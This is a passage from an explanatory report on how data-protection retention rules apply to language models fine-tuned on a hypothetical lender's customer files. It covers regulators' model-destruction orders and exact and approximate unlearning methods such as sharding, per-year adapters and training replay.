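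The clause would rarely matter for the lender because payment histories are not special category data, although a customer might mention an illness in an email explaining a missed payment. It also wouldn't help a hospital that fine-tuned a model on patient records, because the hospital would have chosen those records deliberately.

The clause would set conditions only for lifting the ban on sensitive data, so a developer that met them with a filter might still face an erasure request under Article 17. But a court could find it odd to require retraining to remove the date of a missed payment when the law allowed a filter for a medical diagnosis. Developers would probably use that comparison to argue for filters in general.

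The governments' position could also lead to more erasure requests. People can currently object to processing mainly when the controller relies on legitimate interests or a public task. KIberblick reports that the right to object would apply to all AI processing of personal data, whatever its legal basis. A successful objection is a ground for erasure, so people whose data a company used under a contract, for example, would gain a new way to request its removal. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments left the definition of personal data unchanged. The EDPB's test for whether a model is anonymous would therefore keep the same legal basis.

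Privacy campaigners oppose the package mainly because it would make training easier. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people have entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use". His organisation, noyb, wrote in *AI* (2026) that the governments' text creates "massive loopholes for AI". Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, similarly describes the governments' position as making data easier to use, often at the expense of data protection. These objections also matter for deletion, because if more models are trained on personal data, people may later want it removed from more of them.

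Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, although Germany's main complaint was weak protection for trade secrets. None of this is law, and any part of the text could change in negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission.

### When 20,000 files expire together

Retraining is more likely to be proportionate when many files expire together. If retraining costs the lender €2,000, it would weigh that full amount against one person's interests for a single customer's request, but only 10 cents per file for the 20,000 files that expire in a year. The CNIL allows controllers to combine requests into one retraining, and the case for combining is even stronger for files whose deletion dates the lender already knows.

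Kota's defence of leaving the model unchanged depends on there being only one request, so it doesn't work for the annual expiry. By Kota's own reasoning, a planned refresh would again be an option, even if tests found no leakage.

The rules on identifying people also fit models poorly. Once the lender destroys the 2020 files, it may no longer be able to find those customers in its model. Article 11 of the GDPR exempts a controller in that position from people's rights under Articles 15 to 20, unless they supply information that identifies them. But Article 11 doesn't mention Article 5, which contains the storage limitation rule. If the weights still held identifiable data about the 2020 customers, Article 11 would not excuse the lender from the duty to stop keeping it. The customers are also unlikely to supply a useful prompt, since they have no reason to know that anything is wrong.

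To stop the model from mentioning the 2020 customers with a blacklist, the lender would have to keep a list of their names after it was supposed to have destroyed their records. The list would grow by 20,000 names a year. The general filter that the CNIL prefers avoids this problem, but it would have to let the model use a current customer's name and payment dates in a reply to that customer.

The deadlines don't fit expiry either, because the period of one to three months starts when the controller receives a request, and files expire without one. If the lender applied the three-month limit anyway and retrained every quarter on unexpired files only, up to 5,000 expired files could still influence the model just before each retraining. The guidance doesn't settle whether that delay is acceptable. A regulator might compare it to the delay in overwriting a backup, although the lender uses the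 model, unlike its backups, to answer customers.

The lender can avoid the delay by leaving out files that will expire while the model is in use. A quarterly model built in January 2026 would then train on 115,000 files instead of 120,000, and an annual one on 100,000. Expiry would not require the lender to remove anything from the weights during the year.

This approach has some support in the CNIL sheet, which says that when people ask for access to their data in a model, the controller may have to tell them how long it will keep the model, or how it decides. The lender could therefore enter the model in its retention schedule alongside the account files, with a deletion date no later than that of the first file to expire. For the annual model, that would be 31 December 2026, and the date would also apply to its checkpoints and copies. A customer who successfully objected in March would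 still need an answer within one to three months, and the lender would have to retrain early or justify using a filter until the end of the year.

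## Orders to destroy models built on data that should have been deleted

If the lender kept using a model that held expired records, a regulator could issue a binding order. In the US, the FTC has several times made companies destroy AI models along with the data used to build them. The EU's best-known deletion order, against the police agency Europol, covered only stored data.

### Everalbum

Everalbum, a Californian company that also traded as Paravision, ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC (2021) alleged that the company had promised to delete the photos and videos of users who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely. Everalbum had also switched on face recognition for most users, who couldn't turn it off. According to the FTC's complaint, the company combined millions of faces from users' photos with publicly available images to develop face recognition technology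 for business customers.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to destroy the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. The company had 90 days to destroy the face embeddings (strings of numbers calculated from pictures of faces) of anyone who had not expressly consented to them. The 90-day deadline also applied to its "Affected Work Product", defined as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from users of its Ever app. The order counted ordinary photographs of people as biometric information.

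This definition sets no minimum share of the training data. It also covers more than the photos Everalbum should already have deleted, so Everalbum had to delete even a model trained only on pictures of current users. The company could still train new models on the photos of users who gave express consent.

Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. If a litigation hold or another legal duty stopped it from deleting something, it had to tell the FTC what the duty was, and then swear to the deletion within 30 days after the duty ended.

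The FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political data firm that harvested information through a Facebook app, had already covered algorithms derived from the data, as Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* notes.

The Everalbum case is a limited precedent for expired records. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court tested the remedy. The order also doesn't tie the destruction of the models to either of the company's alleged faults, so it's unclear whether the FTC would have required it if Everalbum had only kept photos for too long.

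### Kurbo and Alexa

WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case in March 2022 over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that WW had collected children's information without proper parental consent and kept it indefinitely unless a parent asked for deletion. WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the unlawfully collected information and any models or algorithms built with it.

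Amazon's Alexa case is closer to the lender's problem because much of it was about keeping data too long. Until September 2019, Amazon kept children's voice recordings and transcripts indefinitely unless a parent deleted them, according to the FTC's *Complaint for a Civil Case* (2023). Amazon agreed to a $25 million penalty. Samuel Levine, an FTC official, said in the US Department of Justice announcement that the COPPA rule didn't allow companies to keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms".

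The settlement let Amazon keep using algorithms it had already built. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) gave Amazon six months to set up a process for finding children's profiles unused for 18 months. Amazon must delete the personal information in a profile within 90 days of finding it, unless a parent asks to keep the information or the child starts using the profile again. Once Amazon has deleted information, it may not use it to create or improve any "Data Product", a term that includes models. But under the order, this "does not limit" Amazon's use of any data product it created before processing the deletion. The exemption was already in the version that the FTC (2023) filed with the court on 31 May.

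On these terms, the lender could keep running its 2026 model after the 2020 files expired, but couldn't use those files to train its 2027 model. It's less clear whether the lender could build the 2027 model on top of the 2026 one, since that would not use the deleted files directly.

The FTC also demanded that companies destroy models in other cases. On the day it announced the Alexa settlement, it announced one with Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, which had to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that it had reviewed unlawfully. In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to destroy the images from its in-store face recognition system and any models or algorithms built with them, to tell outside companies to delete theirs, and not to use the technology for surveillance for five years. The main complaint was that the system wrongly flagged customers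 as likely shoplifters, so the case has little to do with retention periods.

None of this explains why Amazon could keep Alexa's models while Kurbo had to destroy its own. One plausible reason is that Amazon could lawfully use recordings from a great many adults, and destroying every model trained on a child's voice might have disabled the whole service. If so, the FTC was already weighing the disruption that destroying models would cause, although the order doesn't mention it.

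### Europol

National police forces send Europol very large files, such as the contents of seized devices. Europol's governing law let it process data only about certain categories of people, including suspects, victims, witnesses and contacts. The files were often too big for staff to know on arrival whose data they contained. Europol had no deadline for sorting them, and the EDPS (2022) found that this could in principle take years. ITPro's *Europol ordered to delete huge cache of unlawfully stored data* repeats an estimate from The Guardian that Europol held at least four petabytes (four million gigabytes).

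The EDPS admonished Europol in September 2020 and later told it to set a maximum retention period. Europol refused, saying it would keep data for as long as was necessary and proportionate for the investigation concerned. It argued that criminal networks commonly operate for more than ten years and that new information can show that old data is important. As a compromise, it offered a limit of 12 months, extendable by six months, with no fixed limit for data from specific ongoing investigations.

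The EDPS notified Europol of its order on 3 January 2022. From the next day, Europol had six months to sort each new dataset and had to erase whatever it had not sorted by then. It had 12 months for the datasets it already held. No law set a period for this kind of sorting, so the EDPS borrowed the six months from a rule on checking whether data is relevant to Europol's work. The EDPS explained in its published answers to questions about the order that the aim was to protect people with no clear link to crime from being wrongly connected to it.

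The order covered datasets and did not mention models. It barred Europol from processing unsorted data except to sort it, which would rule out training a new model on that data. But it gave no instructions about models Europol had already trained.

This matters because Europol had been experimenting with machine learning. Solomon's *Hungry for data* (2025) reports that by late 2020 Europol was planning to train seven models to flag suspicious conversations on EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that police had hacked. Europol held more than 60 million of the network's messages. The EDPS's *Opinion on a Prior Consultation Requested by Europol* (2022), which the EDPS signed in March 2021 and later released with redactions, appears to concern the same project. Europol intended to further train existing models, including the language model BERT, on data from an investigation.

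The EDPS doubted that fine-tuning a model on an investigation's data counted as analysing that data to support the investigation, the legal basis Europol intended to use. Europol wanted to keep its hand-labelled training sets for a period the controller would decide, and the EDPS told it to justify and record that period. The EDPS also asked for assurance that the data complied with the limits on categories of people, the same limits that led to the 2022 order. It concluded that it had too little information to judge whether the project was lawful.

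Europol stopped developing the models in February 2021 and never used them in operations. EDPS inspectors visited that September, and Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data* quotes their finding that Europol had drafted all the documents they received about the models' development after that work stopped. Neither news report establishes whether Europol deleted the models, or whether the 2022 order on unsorted data covered the EncroChat messages. The case shows a regulator enforcing a retention period on data that Europol might have used for training, but not ordering the destruction of a model.

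Five months after the order, the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2022/991* (2022), which gave Europol a period to sort the data it already held. It also let Europol, under certain conditions, use data outside the permitted categories in an ongoing investigation if it had received the data before 28 June 2022. Wahl (2023) explains in *General Court* that member states could authorise this use retroactively.

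The EDPS argued that the changes legalised Europol's practices after the fact and in effect annulled its order. It sued to overturn them, but the EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2023 because the provisions did not directly affect the EDPS's legal situation (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023). The court did not decide whether the provisions were lawful. The EDPS appealed, and in May 2025 an Advocate General supported its right to sue (Riehle, *AG*).

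The 2022 law also gave Europol power to develop AI. Solomon reports that Europol had seven models in development by February 2025. That May, the EDPS published its *Executive summary of a Prior Consultation Opinion on Europol's 'Machine Learning Toolbox'* (2025).

### What the EDPB says authorities may order

EDPB Opinion 28/2024 describes the corrective powers that authorities have under the GDPR when a company has developed a model by processing personal data unlawfully. An authority can fine the company or temporarily restrict the processing. It can also order the company to erase the part of the dataset that was processed unlawfully. Where that isn't possible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, if this is proportionate. In deciding whether it is, the authority can consider how the company could fix the problem, such as by retraining the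 model.

The effect of unlawful training on later use of the model depends on whether the weights still hold personal data. If they do and the same company puts the model into service, the authority has to decide case by case how far the unlawful training affects that use. If the company relies on legitimate interests, the unlawful training is a factor in the balancing test. A different company that deploys the model should check for itself, for example, where the training data came from and whether a court or authority has already found a violation.

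If the company can show that it made the model anonymous before putting it into service, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, so the unlawful training doesn't make later use unlawful. The company must still have a lawful basis for any new personal data it processes with the model, such as incoming emails, and an authority can still penalise it for the original training.

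The Everalbum order required the company to destroy its models because of how it made them, whether or not anyone could recover a face from them. Under the EDPB's opinion, by contrast, a company that trained a useful model unlawfully might keep it if the weights contained no personal data. That makes sense if the aim is to protect the people in the training set, but it deters unlawful training less than the Everalbum approach does.

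The opinion's scenarios all begin with unlawful training, which doesn't fit the lender. The lender was entitled to hold the 2020 files in January 2026, and if it also had a legal ground for training on them, the problem arises only when the files expire. An authority could instead order erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR, using its power in Article 58(2)(g). The Court of Justice confirmed in the Újpest case that this doesn't require a customer's request. The authority would first have to establish that the weights held the customers' data. If the lender had trained on files that were already past their deletion date, its position would be much closer to Everalbum's.

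### A whole model, one cohort or one person

An order could require an organisation to destroy the model, remove the influence of a group of records, or remove the influence of one person's records. For the lender, this would mean deleting the adapter, removing the influence of the 20,000 files from 2020, or removing the influence of the file on the customer with the false default.

Everalbum, WW, Ring and Rite Aid all had to destroy whole models. Under an order with the same definition of "Affected Work Product", a lender that had fine-tuned a model would have to delete its adapter, every checkpoint, any version merged into the base model, and probably a 2027 model built on the 2026 one. It could keep the original base model, because another company developed that without the lender's files.

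None of these orders required a company to keep a model and remove one cohort from it. The Alexa order singled out children's inactive profiles and the Europol order singled out unsorted datasets, but only in stored data. The EDPB's mention of retraining suggests how an authority could go further. An order to retrain a model without the 2020 files would have the same effect as an order to remove them from its weights.

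The orders also didn't require anyone to remove one person's data from a model. Amazon must delete an individual's recordings on request, but the exemption for existing models covers those requests too. In March 2025, however, the campaign group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority about a ChatGPT reply that falsely described a man as having murdered his children. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to fine-tune the model so that it stopped producing such results.

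Destruction is the easiest of the three to enforce. The FTC could accept a sworn statement from Everalbum that the models were gone, and an inspector could check by looking for the files. If a company keeps its model and says it has removed 20,000 customers' data from it, someone has to test the weights to check that claim. Deleting a model also can't expose anyone else's data, whereas retraining did in experiments by Borkar and colleagues.

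### For and against destroying the model

One argument for destroying models is that companies should not profit from breaking the rules. If a company only has to delete the data, it can train on records it should not have, wait until a regulator notices and keep the improved product. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* reports that Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, argued that Everalbum must forfeit the fruits of its deception. The order contained no fine, so without the requirement to delete models, Everalbum would have lost little more than old photos and embeddings.

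In her 2022 article *Algorithmic Destruction*, the law professor Tiffany Li argues that destroying a model can protect privacy in a way that deleting its training data can't, because it also removes the data's lasting imprint on the model, which she calls an "algorithmic shadow". But she warns that the remedy could hurt small companies and discourage innovation, since a start-up may have only one model while a large company can afford to build another.

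Daniel Wilf-Townsend, also a law professor, makes the main argument against the remedy in *The Deletion Remedy*. He accepts that it can deter wrongdoing and stop continuing harm, but objects that it applies to any model trained on any amount of illicit data, however little that data contributed to the company's gains or to the harm. Suppose the lender's deletion software failed for one day, and the 55 files it should have deleted that day ended up in the training set. They would make up about 0.05% of the set, yet under the Everalbum wording the lender would lose the entire model.

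Wilf-Townsend would keep the remedy but have courts and agencies apply the traditional tests for remedies in equity, the branch of law concerned with fairness. They would consider how much the company knew, how blameworthy it was, how the hardship to each side compares, and whether a narrower remedy would work. These tests distinguish the lender with a one-day software fault from one that knowingly trained on expired files because those files improved the model. Everalbum would do badly on knowledge and blame because it allegedly broke an explicit promise to its users.

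*AI Model Disgorgement*, a 2023 paper by Achille, Kearns and colleagues, describes narrower remedies than destroying a model. In law, disgorgement means giving up the gains from wrongdoing. The paper uses the term for removing improperly used data and its effects on a model, ideally without retraining from scratch. Some of the methods work on a finished model, while others require preparation before training, such as keeping groups of records in separate components or limiting how much any one record can affect the weights. If such methods work, they weaken the case for destroying the whole model. But they deter less than destruction does, because the company keeps whatever the rest of its data contributed.

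The objection about disproportionate loss is strongest for large general models, because huge numbers of people may depend on them. It is much weaker for the lender's adapter. If a new training run costs €2,000 and the lender still holds 100,000 files it may lawfully use for training, it can replace the destroyed adapter for that sum after a short interruption. The loss would be much greater if the lender's hosting company no longer accepted training jobs.

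## Retraining without the expired records

The lender removes the 2020 files from the training set and fine-tunes the original base model again on the other 100,000 files. The new weights therefore can't hold anything from a 2020 file unless its content reached the training set by another route. Researchers judge other removal methods against this result. They call a method exact unlearning if it provably produces what training without the deleted records would have produced.

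Retraining without the expired records can produce different weights each time, because the order of the files and the random numbers used in training also affect them. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore counts a deletion as successful if every possible model is exactly as likely as it would be if the training set had never contained the record.

### What a new run costs

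The computation needed for retraining depends mostly on whether a developer has to redo the base model or only the fine-tuning. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a base model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens. This took three days on 512 Nvidia H100 processors, or about 37,000 processor-hours.

Fine-tuning takes far less computing time than training a base model. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) continued training Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on 20,256 examples. One pass took 53 minutes on a single A100, an older Nvidia processor. Five passes over 4,000 examples with the smaller Llama 3.2 1B took 29 minutes on a workstation graphics card. Shi and colleagues' base model, which was larger, needed about 40,000 times as many processor-hours as the Pythia run.

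The lender's three passes over 120,000 files would take about 16 hours on one processor at the speed of the Pythia run, and a new run without the 2020 files would take about 13. A bigger model would take longer. The lender might still spend more on testing the new model than on training it, because Borkar and colleagues found that retraining can expose people whose details no earlier test had recovered.

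### Training in shards

A 16-hour run is practical once a year, but the lender would not want to repeat it for every customer who asks for erasure. Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training for such requests.

The developer splits the training set at random into shards, with each record in only one, and trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange nothing during training, so a record can affect only one of them. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices. It trains the model on the first slice and saves a checkpoint, then trains on the first two slices together and saves another, and so on. To delete a record, the developer returns to the last checkpoint saved before that record's slice was added and retrains only that shard's model from there, without the record. In use, every model gives an answer and the system returns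 the most common one.

With 20 shards, each of the lender's models would train on 6,000 files. A single erasure request has a 95% chance of missing any given shard, so if the lender handled ten requests together, the number of shards affected would be about

$$20\times\left(1-0.95^{10}\right)\approx 8$$

The lender would then retrain on about 48,000 files instead of nearly 120,000. Sixty requests would affect 19 of the 20 shards, which is why Bourtoule and colleagues found no speed-up once requests exceeded three times the number of shards. The yearly expiry would leave about 1,000 expired files in every shard, so the lender would have to retrain all 20 models. Slicing wouldn't help much either, because some of those files would almost certainly be in each shard's first slice.

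The table gives the measured results for 20 shards of 50 slices each, compared with retraining one model on everything.

| Task | Requests | Speed-up | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying shoppers by their purchases | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| Reading house numbers in photographs | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| Naming objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

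In the ImageNet figure, an answer is right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. The loss was so large because each model saw too few examples of each of the 1,000 kinds of object. It was smaller when the models started from one already trained on other images. On a task with 100 kinds of object and ten shards, the accuracy of the single best guess then fell by about 4 points. This is closer to the lender's situation, because its base model can already write.

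Voting is harder to adapt to text generation, because 20 models can vote on a label but would rarely write the same reply to a customer. The lender could instead average the models' probabilities for each token, but it would then have to run all 20 models to produce every token.

According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the exact guarantee also requires that deletion requests not depend on the models the developer has released. A customer who asks for erasure after seeing the model repeat a missed payment breaks this condition, because the request depends on what the model had learned. Deleting records when they expire meets the condition, because each account's closing date fixed the expiry date before training began.

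### Versions for fine-tuned language models

Adapters reduce the storage that sharding needs, because all the shards can share one frozen base model and each needs only its own small set of weights. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that also avoids most retraining. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. The method trains the adapter weights in one layer on the first slice of data, freezes them, trains those in the next layer on the first two slices, and continues down the stack. If someone deletes a record from the fourth slice, the developer switches off the adapter weights for that slice and every later one, and keeps the earlier weights, which were trained without that record.

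A deletion from the first slice would switch off every layer of the adapter, so the developer trains several copies with the slices in different orders and uses whichever copy has lost the least. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, SISA needed 2.8 times as much computing time as this method to handle 1,000 deletions, and retraining after each request needed 25 times as much. The layered training itself reduced quality only slightly. Llama 2 13B scored 51.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 51.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. But Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested deletion only on images, so it's unclear how much worse a language model writes after losing several adapter layers.

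In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025), Kuo, Setlur and colleagues fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each group of records, such as one user's posts. They add the changes from every copy to the base model, then discard the copies. To delete a group, they retrain its copy, which must reproduce the original exactly, and subtract its changes from the combined model. Deleting 500 groups one after another this way takes about 250 times less training than retraining the whole model each time.

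The merged model often performs poorly because the changes interfere with one another. A model merged from 200 others, each trained on facts about a different fictional author, did no better than the base model before any fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues propose storing a mask for each group that selects the weights that matter to it, and this restored nearly all the lost performance. The lender would gain little from masks, because it answers emails from current customers, who belong to none of the groups it trained on, and without a mask the model performs like the plain merged one.

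FlexOlmo keeps the components separate in the finished model. Each data owner trains an "expert", a block of weights used alongside a frozen public model, and a router chooses which experts process each token. Removing an expert and its router entry removes everything the model learned from that owner's data. With experts for mathematics, code and educational text, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 across a set of benchmarks, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A similar model trained on all the data scored 51.5 but used about twice as much computing. In a larger version, removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and hardly affected anything else.

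Each of those experts trained on 50 billion tokens, while the lender's files might total 60 million, so the results are only loosely relevant to the lender. Keeping records in a separate expert also doesn't protect the people in them while that expert is part of the model. Shi and colleagues could extract 0.7% of a sample of mathematics documents from the combined model, compared with 0.1% from a public model that had never trained on them.

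A developer can also skip fine-tuning and put a few example replies in the prompt. In *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024) describe a way of choosing these examples so that the computation needed to delete one doesn't depend on the size of the model or dataset. The model has to process the examples again for every query, but even counting that extra computation, the researchers conclude that this approach is often better where people may ask for deletion. The lender would first have to remove names and payment details from its examples, or one customer's data would be in the prompt for another's reply.

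### Replaying the original run

The replay method in *Unlearning at Scale* keeps one ordinary model and logs which examples, random seed and step size were used for every small batch in training. To delete some examples, the developer goes back to a checkpoint from before their first use and repeats the run from the log. The software replaces each deleted example with a dummy that has no effect on the weights.

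Abdullah X removed a random 5% of the examples from the Pythia run and repeated the run twice. In one repeat, the deleted text was no longer in the data store. All 2.8 billion weights were bit-for-bit identical between the two repeats. In tests on a smaller model, leaving out the deleted examples and regrouping the rest gave different weights, although that is an equally legitimate way to retrain.

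Replay saves hardly any time when the deleted examples are scattered. The Pythia replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. If $m$ deleted examples fall at random places in a single pass, the share of the run that the developer has to repeat averages about

$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

This is half the run for one example, 95% for 20, and practically all of it for the lender's 20,000 expired files. The lender could avoid any replay by training on the 2020 files last, after finishing all its passes over the other years. It could then return to the checkpoint from just before those files, which would already be the model it wanted.

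### One adapter for each closure year

Random shards suit deletion requests that could come from anyone. Bourtoule and colleagues also tried grouping records by how likely people were to request deletion. They imagined a company with customers in three countries with different rates of deletion requests, and put the records of the people most likely to ask into a few small shards. This reduced the amount of data the company had to retrain on, but accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for random shards.

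The lender can do better than estimate, because it knows when each file will expire. Suppose it trains a separate adapter on each closure year, always starting from the original base model, and averages their contributions. In the notation used earlier for adapters, an input $x$ then produces

$$y = W_0x + \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=2020}^{2025}B_jA_jx$$

When the 2020 files expire, the lender deletes $B_{2020}$ and $A_{2020}$ and divides by five instead of six. The remaining model is the one the lender would have had if it had never trained on a 2020 file. If a customer from 2023 asks for erasure, the lender retrains one adapter on 19,999 files, which would take under three hours at the speed of the Pythia run.

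However, the accounts closed in 2020 reach their deletion dates throughout 2026, from the start of January to the end of December. To avoid holding expired data, the lender would have to drop the 2020 adapter in early January, so there would be little point in training one. Quarterly adapters would lose at most three months of use, and with 5,000 files each they would still have more examples than the hundreds or thousands that Microsoft recommends. But the lender would have to combine 24 of them, and Kuo and colleagues found that merging works less well as the number of models grows.

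The layered method instead uses a single set of adapter weights. The lender would train the first layer on the 2025 files, which expire last, the next on the 2025 and 2024 files together, and the final one on all six years. Each January, it would switch off the most recently trained layer. This works until the lender has to add the files closed in 2026. Those expire after all the others, so they belong at the start of the sequence, and adding them there means retraining every layer. If the lender added them at the end instead, their layer would also depend on the 2021 files and would have to be switched off when those expired.

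None of these experiments arranged data by expiry date, so the lender would have to test whether five or six averaged adapters produce text as good as that from one adapter trained on everything. The files' contents may also differ from year to year. If only the 2020 files mention a loan that the lender no longer sells, dropping the adapter trained on them could leave the model unable to answer questions about that loan.

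### What breaks the separation

Deleting an adapter removes a year's influence only if nothing else depended on that year. The most obvious mistake is to train each year's adapter on top of the last. If the 2021 adapter starts from the 2020 adapter's weights, deleting the 2020 adapter leaves its influence in the 2021 adapter and every later one. Grasshoff and colleagues describe models that keep learning from new data as a branching chain, in which each version implicitly depends on all the data before it. One deletion then requires changes to every version that follows.

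Choices the lender makes by looking at all the data can also carry information from one part of the data to another. Kuo and colleagues give the example of sorting records into clusters by content. Without one person's records, the clusters might have come out differently, so an exact method has to sort again and retrain. Some merging methods have the same problem because they use all the models together to set the direction in which each weight moves. To avoid this, Kuo and colleagues pick the directions at random before training starts.

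How much this matters depends on how much information the choice can hold. If the lender used all six years to decide between two step sizes, the method would no longer be strictly exact, but that decision could hardly reveal that one customer missed a payment. A router with thousands of weights of its own, trained on everyone's emails, could store far more. FlexOlmo's router can be given extra training on public text that resembles each owner's private data. A classifier trained on the private data picks out that text, so the router may keep a faint trace of an owner who later withdraws. Leaving out the extra training gives a cleaner separation and lowered the average score only slightly, from 47.8 to 46.7.

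Expired data can also reach a new model through text that the old model wrote, which is a more serious route. The lender might use the 2026 model to write practice emails for training its successor, or to train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate it (distillation). The new training set would contain none of the 2020 files, but if the old model had put a 2020 customer's name and missed payment into a practice email, the new model would be trained on those details. The lender can avoid this by generating such text with the base model alone, or by labelling each piece with the adapters that helped to produce it, so that it expires when the oldest of them does.

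The same facts may also appear in more than one file. A customer who closed one account in 2020 and another in 2023 has a file in each of two adapters, and the later file may repeat part of the earlier payment history. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, warn that a convenient list of records to forget can omit others that contributed the same information. The lender may be entitled to keep the 2023 file, but it should check whether it needs the older history in that file.

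### Keeping the data needed to retrain

Retraining without the expired records requires the remaining training data and usually a record of where each example was used in training. Organisations face pressure to delete both after training because of the storage limitation principle. Retraining methods differ in how much of this information they need.

| Method | What the lender needs in order to remove the 2020 files |
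|---|---|
| Full retraining | The files from 2021 to 2025 |
| Random shards | The files from 2021 to 2025, and a way to tell which shard each file is in |
| Merged models | The 2020 files themselves, or a saved copy of the adapter trained on them |
| Replay | The files from 2021 to 2025, an early enough checkpoint and the training log |
| One adapter per year, or layers in order of expiry | Only the adapter weights |

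Merging requires the lender to train on the expired files once more, before destroying them, to subtract them from the model. Kuo and colleagues accept that their method can't be used once the data is gone.

The lender is fairly well placed to use the other methods. It may keep the account files until they expire anyway, so it doesn't need a second copy for training. It can keep the program that turned files into training examples and rerun it on the current database. The new examples will then leave out files it has destroyed and include corrections it has made. It would still have to justify using the files each time it trains, and it should delete the temporary training file afterwards.

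Organisations that delete their records sooner find it harder to remove one person's data from a model. Suppose a company keeps customer chats for 30 days and expects to use a model trained on them for two years. After a month it has none of the training data left, so it can't retrain the model without that person's chats. If it has to remove their influence exactly, it can only discard the model and train another on newer chats. Keeping the old chats for two years in case someone asks for erasure would mean holding everyone's data longer to protect the few who do.

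The CNIL doesn't require a controller that can't identify the people in its training data to keep that data just so that it can retrain later. This is sensible as far as the files are concerned, but a controller can follow the guidance and end up with a model it can't retrain. It can avoid this by giving the model its own deletion date in the retention schedule, no later than the data's.

Keeping a record of where each example was used in training can also be a problem. The replay log lists the identifier of every example in order, including deleted ones. Abdullah X notes that keeping an identifier that reveals who someone is may conflict with a deletion policy, and suggests replacing it with a coded marker. With random shards, the lender could calculate the shard from the account number instead of keeping a list. With yearly adapters, it needs no list because each file already contains the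 closing date.

### Replacing the old versions

Retraining a model protects nobody if the old version is still in use, and an attacker with access to both can extract more of the removed data than from the old version alone. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) tested an attacker who compares the two versions to work out what the developer removed. In tests with two language models and three datasets, the attacker could extract very little from the retrained models alone. Access to both versions raised two measures of successful extraction by 14% to 178% compared with access to only the old one. The lender should therefore destroy its old adapters and checkpoints as soon as the new version works, although someone who saved the old model's answers may still be able to compare them with the new model's.

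Where a model has to be replaced depends on who has it. Grasshoff and colleagues distinguish three cases. In one, the controller only offers the model as a service, as the lender does with its customers, and has to update it in one place.

If the controller has given the weights to known recipients, it generally has to tell them about an erasure under Article 19 of the GDPR. Suppose the lender had shared its model with three other banks. At two bytes per weight, it would have to send each bank about 14 gigabytes to replace a 7-billion-weight model, or about 20 megabytes to replace an adapter with 10 million weights. With separate yearly adapters, it would only have to tell the banks to delete one. Because it knows the expiry dates, it could also write them into the contract from the start. It would still rely on the other banks to comply, and Xu and colleagues point out that a recipient's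 acknowledgement doesn't verify that the recipient has removed anything.

If the controller has published the weights, it must take reasonable steps under Article 17(2) to inform other controllers. Grasshoff and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to reach everyone who has downloaded a popular model. Meta's Llama models had passed a billion downloads by March 2025. Published models could include an update mechanism like ordinary software's, but nobody can force the people who downloaded them to install the updates. A lender that expects to delete records every year therefore shouldn't publish weights trained on them.

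Even recipients who install the new version may have built other models from the old one. These are the "models in the dark", and replacing the original doesn't change them. Each organisation in the chain usually knows only its immediate neighbours, so the lender might be able to notify the three banks but not a software company that got a modified copy from one of them. To remove the 2020 files from that copy, the software company would have to rebuild it from the corrected model.

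When a lender fine-tunes a model on a vendor's service, such as Microsoft's, the lender decides what goes into the training file and when to delete the model, but the vendor controls the hardware and software. The lender therefore cannot use exact replay or average several adapters inside one model unless the vendor supports it. The lender could still train a separate model for each closure year and send each email to one of them.

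The lender should make that choice before the vendor stops accepting training jobs, as OpenAI plans to. After that, the lender would have to give up a single model trained on all six years as soon as the first files expired. If it had a model for each year, it could delete the expired one and keep using the rest, since deletion doesn't require a training job.

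## Unlearning by adjusting the weights

Approximate unlearning would let the lender avoid retraining for every erasure request. The method adjusts the existing model's weights through a short extra round of training, so that the model behaves roughly as if it had never trained on the deleted records. It does not guarantee this result, so the case for using it depends on experiments.

### What goes in and what comes out

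An approximate method starts with the finished model and a forget set, the training records to remove. It usually also takes a retain set, some or all of the records that stay. It returns new weights for the same model. Most methods look for weights that make this sum small:

$$J(\theta)=L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

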